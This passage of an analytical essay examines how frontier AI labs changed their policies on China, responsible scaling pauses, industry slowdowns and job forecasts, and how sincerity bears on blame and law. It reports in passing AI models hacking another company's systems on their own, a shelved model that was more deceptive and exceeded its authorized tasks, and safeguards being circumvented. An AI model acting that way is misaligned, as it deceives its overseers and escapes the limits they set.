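The timing gives Anthropic's side some support. China announced its plan for AI leadership in 2017, five years before the United States imposed its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. The controls may have made Chinese companies more determined to replace American chips, but they did not create China's ambition to lead in AI. To settle the dispute, we would need to know how fast China's chip industry would have grown without the controls, which nobody can observe.

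### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's treatment of its own customers is a better test, because turning them away loses it revenue. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China and other places where it does not offer Claude. The ownership rule was new, and RTÉ reported that it applies wherever the customer operates, so it reached subsidiaries abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that OpenAI's products were already unavailable in China and that Anthropic was widening its own earlier restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore overstated the change when it called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China.

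An Anthropic executive put the cost in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". The company's annual revenue run rate was then more than $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been up to 4% of it. That is a real sacrifice, but not a dangerous one for a company investors had just valued at $183 billion. By February 2026, Amodei was describing the cost as "several hundred million dollars". The loss may have been larger than expected, but he was also trying to show an angry government that Anthropic was patriotic, which gave him a reason to choose the larger-sounding phrase.

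Unlike chip controls, the rule did not hurt Anthropic's American rivals and may have sent them business, since a Chinese-owned company in Singapore that lost access to Claude could try another American model. Anthropic had some commercial reasons for the rule. It also warned that such customers could use Claude to help train competing models, and a reputation for caution may help it win government contracts. But a company that cared only about revenue would probably have waited for its rivals to adopt the same rule, so I would be surprised if concern about China played no part.

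Anthropic described its rule on customers as a restriction on "authoritarian" regimes in the same month that it announced Qatar's investment. The two policies can be reconciled, because a customer can use Claude to build things whereas a small shareholder mostly receives money, but Anthropic was stricter about its customers than about its investors.

### Export controls on Anthropic's own models

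In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to order Anthropic to keep its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later.

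China's role in the order is unclear. Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards, and unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it. According to Fortune's account of Amazon's warning (2026), Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

Anthropic called the order a possible "misunderstanding" over security flaws. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). A company can accept a government power and object to how officials use it, so this position is consistent with supporting controls on chips. We would also expect it from a company that had just lost access to its customers.

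After the episode, Nvidia's argument gained support from someone who does not sell chips. Martin Chorzempa, who studies technology and national security at the Peterson Institute, told Axios that whenever a country uses export controls, "you encourage the development of alternative suppliers" (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). He thought foreign customers would now see an advantage in open models, which Washington cannot switch off. Axios expected Chinese developers to benefit.

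Anyone who accepts this reasoning for models but still supports controls on chips has to explain the difference. The most plausible explanation is that chips are much harder to replace. A customer can switch from Claude to a Chinese model within days, but a country that loses access to advanced chips needs years to build the factories and machines to make its own.

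## Changes of view about slowing down, and about jobs

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that its rivals would carry on. By September its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of three competitors agreed with him. In between, he and Altman softened their forecasts of how many jobs AI would destroy. Neither growing greed nor growing fear alone explains all three changes, because Anthropic removed a restraint when it dropped the promise, its chief executive sought one when he called for a slowdown, and the milder forecasts made AI sound less threatening.

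### What Anthropic had promised

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. It put its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the requirements for the next level.

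It also described how the pause would work. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model just below the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before the next test, and the danger level would still be 1.5 times higher (6 divided by 4). If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

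Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the policy that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could loosen its rules after consulting governments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a much wider exception. The company still promised to pause training if its security was not good enough. But it now said that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small, the argument it had rejected in 2023. It promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

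### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself. It still promises to delay "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress into one, but only in two situations.

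| Version | Promise | What it says about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause whenever safety measures fall behind the models | Their models are no excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| March 2025 | Pause training if the required security is not ready | Anthropic may lower its requirements if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay highly capable models until the risk is contained or matches that of careful rivals | The promise applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures |

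The word "all" makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four such competitors and each is 80% likely to have strong measures. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four have them is only 41%. People worry most about a close race with one careless company, and in that situation Anthropic has not promised to delay anything.

In exchange, outsiders get more information. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than "hard commitments". If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because others are just as dangerous, it has to explain the comparison and get its board's approval.

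### Kaplan's and Karnofsky's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were "blazing ahead" (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). Anthropic made the same argument in the policy itself, citing a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

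Anthropic's announcement (2026) listed three difficulties: the political climate had turned against regulation, the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and tests were much more ambiguous than expected. In May 2025 the company had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models would be of little help to someone making a biological weapon. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still couldn't show that the models were dangerous. A company that pauses when it can no longer prove safety may therefore stop long before it can persuade a government that there is a danger.

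The ambiguity is the best candidate for something Anthropic learned. Nobody needed two and a half years to discover that rivals might not stop.

Holden Karnofsky gave a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He led the rewrite and had been pushing for the change for about a year. The next safety levels, as most people understood them, required protection against hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready without pausing, perhaps for years.

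He thought the prospect of a pause was also damaging the company's judgment. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because finding that they had them could have forced Anthropic to stop. He did not think his colleagues had made unreasonable decisions, but he wished they were not under that pressure.

This is a rare description from inside a lab of the conditions that encourage motivated reasoning, in which the evidence is ambiguous and an unwelcome answer would be very expensive. It supports his case for the revision, because staff who no longer have to fear a pause should find it easier to report danger honestly. But their reports will also matter less, because a finding of danger no longer triggers a pause by itself.

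Karnofsky, who wrote in a personal capacity, didn't share all of the company's reasoning. Anthropic cited the political climate as one reason, but he said his view of it had not changed recently. He also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back. He believed some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

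Anthropic soon had more to gain from having dropped the promise. In an amended filing for its share sale in November 2026, it said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The nearest equivalent in its 2025 policy was a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which required at least protection against theft by states. Under the old rules, Anthropic might have faced a pause in the same month its shares began trading.

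### The critics' answers

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. Many of Anthropic's staff apparently saw it that way too. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

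Critics also objected that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. The 2023 policy did allow revisions with the board's approval, but Anthropic had said it expected most of them to be "incremental", and replacing the central promise was a bigger change than that.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but wrote that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That is true of the 2025 version but a stretch for the 2023 one, whose exception covered only an extreme emergency. In version 3.0, Anthropic simplified in the opposite direction by writing that its previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That leaves out the escape clause it had published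 in March 2025.

One commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned money. Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and so did Karnofsky's household, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. That is a strong motive, and it already existed in 2023, because she had co-founded the company. Still, Karnofsky defended escape clauses of this kind that year, before he joined Anthropic. METR's original proposal contained one, which would have required a company using it to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

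Critics can also revise their accounts of what they used to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that he had never believed in the policy and asked others to learn from how often his cynicism proved right. A reader of the LessWrong copy reasonably asked where he had called the policy empty beforehand.

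### From a proposal to a common position

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" (Pigman, 2026, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*). It warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, which matches what it had said in February. A cynic would point out that Anthropic had dropped a promise it could keep by itself and was now proposing a slowdown that depended on other companies.

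The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). He had read Amodei's essays and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The proposal also came three days after Anthropic disclosed its plans for a share sale, and a warning that AI might escape human control advertises the product's power to investors.

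Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed that regulation was needed. Less than a week later, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). Altman said on a podcast that this was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reported that OpenAI had stopped training that model.

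A vivid event can be good evidence, but it should change people's views a lot only if they had thought it unlikely. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* pointed out that models had slipped beyond their developers' control before. Altman may have known this could happen without taking the danger seriously until it happened at his own company. If so, the incident corrected a complacent belief. A year earlier he had told the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous, but now he thought the industry might have to agree to slow down. He still preferred to call this "pacing", according to Kanchwala's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*.

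On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. It soon had more than 1,200 signatures, including some from Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter, but Mark Zuckerberg did not, and wrote that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions".

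Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay that September. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk endorsed the call, and Hassabis later endorsed it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law. It would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

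This went further than Amodei's position at the start of the year, when he wanted transparency rules first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had objected that this approach could take too long, because he expected powerful AI within one or two years and California had needed almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a mild transparency law. By November he had largely accepted the objection.

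### What the labs gave up on their own

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, was still on hold on August 18 (Outlook Business, *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*). Anthropic also paused some training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

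The cost of OpenAI's two-week pause is hard to estimate, but it was at most about $1.9 billion, which is what two weeks of all the company's computing cost at $50 billion a year. The loss was probably a small fraction of that, because the pause affected only part of the training and OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

These pauses weaken the claim that no lab can stop alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described in July as the emerging consensus. OpenAI then stopped some of its work and still released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on September 3. A lab can evidently withstand a pause of two weeks, but this doesn't show that it could withstand the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared.

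Days after that release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). The words "much longer" make his warning consistent with the launch, but without a date, outsiders can't tell when to hold him to it.

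OpenAI made a clearer sacrifice later that month, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), added that the model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

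OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay, since businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The delay was short, too, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders have to take the company's word for much of what happened, and that became harder to do after it fired three safety researchers in October. Even so, a company that talked about safety only to influence governments would have been more likely to patch the model quietly and launch it on time.

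### Capture, collusion and protection from rivals

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation (*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). In November, Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

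The charge is plausible. Large labs can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. A rule that slows everyone equally also helps the leading companies keep their lead.

But the 60-to-90-day wait would be a strange choice for a company interested only in protecting itself from competitors. The best Chinese models are probably about four to seven months behind American ones. If China's labs ignored the rule, two 90-day waits would give them six months to catch up. The American lead would shrink by less than that, because American researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime, but the labs whose AI helps most with research would lose the most. An expensive license for new entrants would have protected Anthropic better.

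The positions of the other companies don't settle the question either. Zuckerberg opposed slowing down, as we would expect from someone whose lab was trying to catch up. Musk's lab was also behind, but he supported slowing down, as we might expect from someone who wants the leaders to wait. Since self-interest could explain both positions, neither is evidence that self-interest was the motive.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

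The subscribers have identified a real problem, even if the public statements turn out not to be an agreement. When competing companies jointly release fewer or weaker products, they may be preventing a catastrophe, saving money at their customers' expense, or both. An agreement supervised by a government would reduce this worry, because officials could check that the labs were limiting only the dangerous work. The lawsuit also made it riskier to keep calling for a slowdown, so Amodei's proposals in November are slightly better evidence of sincere belief than his essay in September.

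### When the cost would fall on everyone

A call for a slowdown looks like a sacrifice, but a company can profit from one if its rivals slow down too. It would lose sales, but it would also save money on chips that it would have bought just to keep up. Suppose a joint slowdown would cost a company $5 billion in sales and save it $6 billion in chips. The company would gain $1 billion, so it should support the idea even if it cared only about profit.

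If the saving were only $3 billion, the slowdown would cost the lab $2 billion, and its support would look more like real concern. But stating support costs far less than slowing down. If the statement raises the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point, its expected cost is $20 million, which a company worth hundreds of billions can easily recover in goodwill.

Suppose that 90% of labs that fear a catastrophe would call for a joint slowdown, and so would 60% of labs that don't. The call then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of real fear. Suppose also that 30% of the fearful labs would stop a major project on their own, compared with 3% of the others. Stopping alone then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which makes it much stronger evidence of real fear than the call.

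The absence of such a decision is weaker evidence. On the same figures, 70% of fearful labs and 97% of the others would carry on, a likelihood ratio of about 0.72. A lab that keeps racing while asking for outside enforcement isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a lab in a real collective action problem would do the same.

Labs could make their calls to slow down more informative without stopping first. Several of Amodei's proposals need no new law. A company can let evaluators work inside its offices without falling behind, so a lab that supports the rule but keeps them out would need to explain why. A lab that waited 90 days alone would lose ground to competitors, but it could publicly promise to wait if named competitors did the same, with an outsider checking. A lab that knew the others would refuse could make this promise without risking a delay, but the promise would become binding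 as soon as they accepted.

### Softer forecasts about jobs

Amodei had made the most alarming prediction, telling Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in an essay in January 2026. Altman had been vaguer in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he expected "whole classes of jobs going away" but also expected the world to get rich so fast that it could afford new policies to cope.

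In May 2026, both men softened their forecasts. That same month, Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to go public.

Employment data gave them some reason to be less alarmed. In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution compared how quickly the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's launch with the pace of change in earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet, and reported no discernible disruption to the labor market as a whole. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The findings are compatible because these workers, the group Amodei had warned about, are a small part of the labor force.

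A year without mass unemployment should not have changed his mind much. Suppose he had thought his forecast was 50% likely to be right, and that the surge in unemployment, if it came, was equally likely to begin in any of the five years. The chance of seeing no surge in the first year would have been 80% if the forecast was right and about 100% if it was wrong. His confidence should therefore have fallen from 50% to 44%.

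A larger change of view would need better evidence, perhaps from the labs' own records of how customers use their models. Companies might turn out to be using AI to do more work rather than to employ fewer people. Publishing the records would help outsiders judge whether this is so.

The commercial motive is harder to identify than the timing suggests. Before a share sale, a forecast of mass unemployment could bring regulation and public anger, but it could also appeal to investors, since a product that replaces half of all junior office workers would earn a great deal of money. Critics who had accused the labs of exaggerating job losses for publicity could now accuse them of playing down the losses for the same reason.

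### The eight tests applied to the three changes

The timing is awkward for all of them. Anthropic dropped its promise in the same month as a large funding round. It softened its job forecast just before announcing plans to sell shares, and called for a worldwide slowdown just after. These coincidences prove little, because a company that raises money this often will be close to a fundraising event almost any time it changes its mind. But Anthropic's support for slowing down began before the July incident, whereas Altman's became much stronger after it.

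The best private record on the slowdown is a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Amodei's public plan the next month sounded tougher. He may have listened to the critics, or he may have been asking for more in public than his company wanted in law.

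Only the pauses and the shelved model pass the test of **cost**, and only modestly. Anthropic does fairly well on **consistency**, because it argued in both February and June that one lab's restraint achieves little unless the others also hold back. Amodei's softer job forecast is harder to reconcile with his expectation of powerful AI within a year or two, though he could believe both if he thought employers would adopt it slowly.

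Anthropic's policy revision does worst on **conditions stated in advance**. The 2025 escape clause depended on a rival's actions, but Anthropic abandoned the promise while acknowledging that others had not yet created the situation it feared. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have looked worse and left the company's judgment distorted in the meantime. That is a good argument for replacing the rule early, but it also means the rule never had to restrain anyone at the higher levels.

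Anthropic's leaders did better on forecasts. They had thought their models might reach the higher thresholds within two years, and the company reported meeting one of them nine months later. Amodei's prediction about unemployment runs until 2030, so it is odd to retreat from it after one year. Nobody can score Altman's forecasts, because he gave no numbers or dates.

**Disinterested observers** had asked for a slowdown long before the labs did, and researchers who held no shares in the labs found less disruption to employment than Amodei had feared. Neither group changed its mind because the labs did. On **accuracy about the past**, Anthropic and Karnofsky each described the old promise in a way that suited their argument, but anyone can check both accounts against the published versions of the promise.

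Karnofsky probably believed what he wrote about the pause, because he held much the same view before he joined Anthropic. But his family already had a stake in the company, so self-interest could still have shaped that view. Anthropic itself rejected the argument about rivals in 2023 and accepted it once a pause became likely and expensive, which looks less like learning. The fear behind the calls for a slowdown is probably real as well, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both stopped some work without being forced to. The milder job forecasts have the weakest support. They required no sacrifice, came at a useful time, and went further than one quiet year could justify unless the two men had seen evidence that the public had not.

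## Whether sincerity matters for accountability

Outsiders often can't tell whether a lab's leaders believed the reasons they gave for a reversal. How much this matters depends on whether the outsider wants to assign blame, seek compensation or decide whether to rely on the lab's next promise.

### Three views of what sincerity changes

On one view, blame depends on sincerity. A liar deliberately controls what other people know, while someone who is honestly wrong has been misled too. If people condemned honest mistakes as harshly as lies, leaders would also have less reason to be honest. But this view rewards self-persuasion. Clifford's shipowner sincerely believed his ship was safe because he had talked himself out of his doubts. If sincerity excused him, a lab could avoid blame by hiring only people who already believed whatever was profitable.

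The opposite view is that sincerity is irrelevant, because the harm and the broken promise are the same either way. Suppose a researcher gives up $200,000 a year in salary to do open research, and the lab stops publishing after two years. She has lost $400,000 whether the leaders lied to her, learned something new or talked themselves into secrecy. A company's promise also has to outlast the people who made it. If new executives could drop it because they sincerely disagreed, nobody could rely on it for long. But this view treats a lab that discovers its promise was dangerous the same as one that never meant to keep it.

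A third view is that sincerity matters only for choosing a remedy and deciding how far to trust the next promise. The researcher deserves the same compensation in every case, but different measures would prevent a repeat. A fine can deter a liar who weighs profits against penalties. It is less of a deterrent to people who think they are keeping their promise, because they don't expect to be fined. Unlike a liar, they need an outsider to test their beliefs.

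Learning that a lab is sincere may improve its credibility less than learning that it follows the evidence. Suppose a lab that follows the evidence keeps 80% of its expensive promises, a lab that believes what suits it keeps 30%, and a lab that lies keeps 20%. An outsider who thinks a lab is equally likely to be any of the three should put the chance that it keeps its next expensive promise at 43%. Learning that the lab is sincere rules out lying and raises the chance to 55%. Learning that it also follows the evidence raises it to 80%.

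### When a sincere belief is culpable

The philosopher Holly Smith studied people who do wrong unknowingly because of something they did earlier. Discussing her work, Talbert (2013) explains that whether a doctor is to blame for prescribing the wrong treatment, believing it is the best one, depends partly on whether an earlier "benighting act" caused the mistake, such as failing to read the patient's chart. A lab commits a benighting act if it cancels a safety test without good reason and then sincerely believes its model is safe.

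*Culpable Ignorance* (Smith 1983) compares the views that ignorance someone is to blame for is no excuse, a partial excuse or a full excuse. If it is a full excuse, the lab deserves blame for canceling the test but no additional blame for releasing the model. Two labs that canceled the same test for the same reason would then be equally blameworthy, even if only one of the models hurt anybody. Smith originally concluded that the two stricter views depend on assuming that luck affects blame, and now thinks that no argument for them is available. The labs could still deserve serious blame if ignorance is a full excuse, because canceling the test may itself have been a serious wrong.

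Miller (2018), in *Circumstantial ignorance and mitigated blameworthiness*, defends ignorance as a partial excuse. People who are unaware of a risk can't show callousness toward it by going ahead, but their earlier conduct can, depending on what they foresaw at the time. Suppose one manager cancels a test to save a week, expecting the model to pass. Another cancels it because she suspects the test will reveal a danger, and later persuades herself that there is none. Both are sincere when they release the model, but the second deserves more blame because she suspected a danger when she cancelled the test.

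Many people who hold convenient beliefs never notice that they are avoiding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out an argument that such people are rarely to blame. On this argument, people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier act that they knew was wrong, or were to blame for not knowing was wrong. Any blame must therefore trace back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong, and often there is no such moment.

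William FitzPatrick rejects this argument with the example of Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are "permissibly aggressive". FitzPatrick holds Potter responsible if his ignorance comes from vices such as arrogance or dismissiveness and he had the ability and opportunity to learn better. Neil Levy replies that Potter doesn't see these traits as vices, so he has no reason from his own point of view to correct them, and that it is therefore unreasonable to expect him to.

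Levy takes a similar view of self-deception. He holds self-deceivers responsible only if they recognize that the subject is important and have some doubt about what they believe, since people have little reason to check a belief they don't doubt. He thinks few self-deceivers meet both conditions.

In *Taking Care*, DeWeese-Boyd (2007) disagrees, arguing that Clifford's shipowner could have taken care even if he had never doubted his ship. Teachers who are certain they entered their students' grades correctly may still check them because mistakes matter. The shipowner might also have looked harder at the evidence if he had expected a wreck to ruin him, which suggests his wish to save money did not make him incapable of checking. DeWeese-Boyd concludes that failing to doubt can itself be negligent. The blame increases with the seriousness of the wrong and decreases with the effort needed to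 resist the bias.

DeWeese-Boyd has the better argument, but the dispute matters less for the leaders of frontier labs, because many of them meet even Levy's conditions. They have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they test their models because they are unsure how dangerous the models are. Holden Karnofsky has described feeling pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. People who know that much about a possible bias have good reason to arrange an outside check, and deserve some blame if they rely on their own judgment alone. A junior employee who joined later and never heard these doubts would be easier to excuse on Levy's account.

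### Where the law considers state of mind

California law treats a promise as fraudulent if the person who made it did not intend to keep it and wanted someone to rely on it. The victim must also have reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. Breaking the promise later is not enough to prove fraud, because people often mean to keep promises and then fail to. A lab that sincerely intended to keep its promise when it made it therefore has a defense against a fraud claim, even if it later changed its mind for self-serving reasons.

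Someone suing for breach of charitable trust has to prove that a trust existed, but not that anyone lied. People who hold property in trust for a charitable purpose have to use it for that purpose, and they can breach the trust by spending it on something else, even if they do so openly and sincerely. Good faith can still affect the remedy, since California courts may excuse a trustee who acted reasonably and in good faith.

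For companies that sell shares to the public, the main precedent on statements of opinion is the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that an opinion in a company's registration statement is false if the company doesn't hold it, but not just because it turns out to be wrong. Even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, investors would expect a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful to have consulted a lawyer.

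This rule became more relevant to AI when Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares. Suppose a lab says in its registration statement that it believes its safeguards are adequate, but omits that its own safety team concluded they were not. The statement could mislead investors even if the chief executive sincerely disagreed with the team.

SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, comes closest to Clifford's standard. Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, developers of frontier models may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith only if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone does not protect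 a lab. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, legislators added this exemption by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The larger developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. Section 22757.15 allows a penalty when they don't, and doesn't mention intent. They can change a framework, but must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. That duty doesn't require the justification to be the deciding reason, so a lab could give a real but minor reason instead. However, a materially misleading account of how it manages catastrophic risk might break the separate ban.

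Enforcement may be weak. Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and OpenAI expects to earn $1 million roughly every 15 minutes in 2026. A large lab would probably worry more about publicity or several violations at once than about a single fine.

In an early dispute under the law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk, which the group said should have triggered special protections against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a misreading but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model.

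The allegation that OpenAI broke its framework depends on what the framework required, not on whether anyone at the company meant to deceive the public. But OpenAI had written the framework, and it published its clarification when it already wanted to release the model. A clarification published months earlier would have been better evidence that the release had not influenced OpenAI's reading of the framework.

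### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to examine the founders' sincerity with sworn testimony and private records. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not sufficient, and mentioned evidence that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit company.

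That October, OpenAI (2025) asked her to decide four claims in its favor without a trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. She refused on January 15, 2026, and sent all four to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

The fraud claims required the judge to consider what Greg Brockman had intended in 2017. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she cited an email from that September in which Shivon Zilis, who has served on OpenAI's board, told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". The judge contrasted this with Brockman's journal entry two months later, in which he did not want to say he was committed to the nonprofit.

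The judge didn't find that Brockman had lied, because at that stage she had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could side with Musk. Brockman could have honestly changed his mind in two months, and Zilis's account of his wishes was secondhand. To prove promissory fraud, Musk would have needed to show what Brockman intended when he gave an assurance. The November entry is useful but not conclusive evidence of that.

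The judge also ruled that Musk could sue even though he had donated through an intermediary. Otherwise, she wrote, many charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce.

In May, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it, AP reported. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. They therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI's founders had broken a promise or meant to break one.

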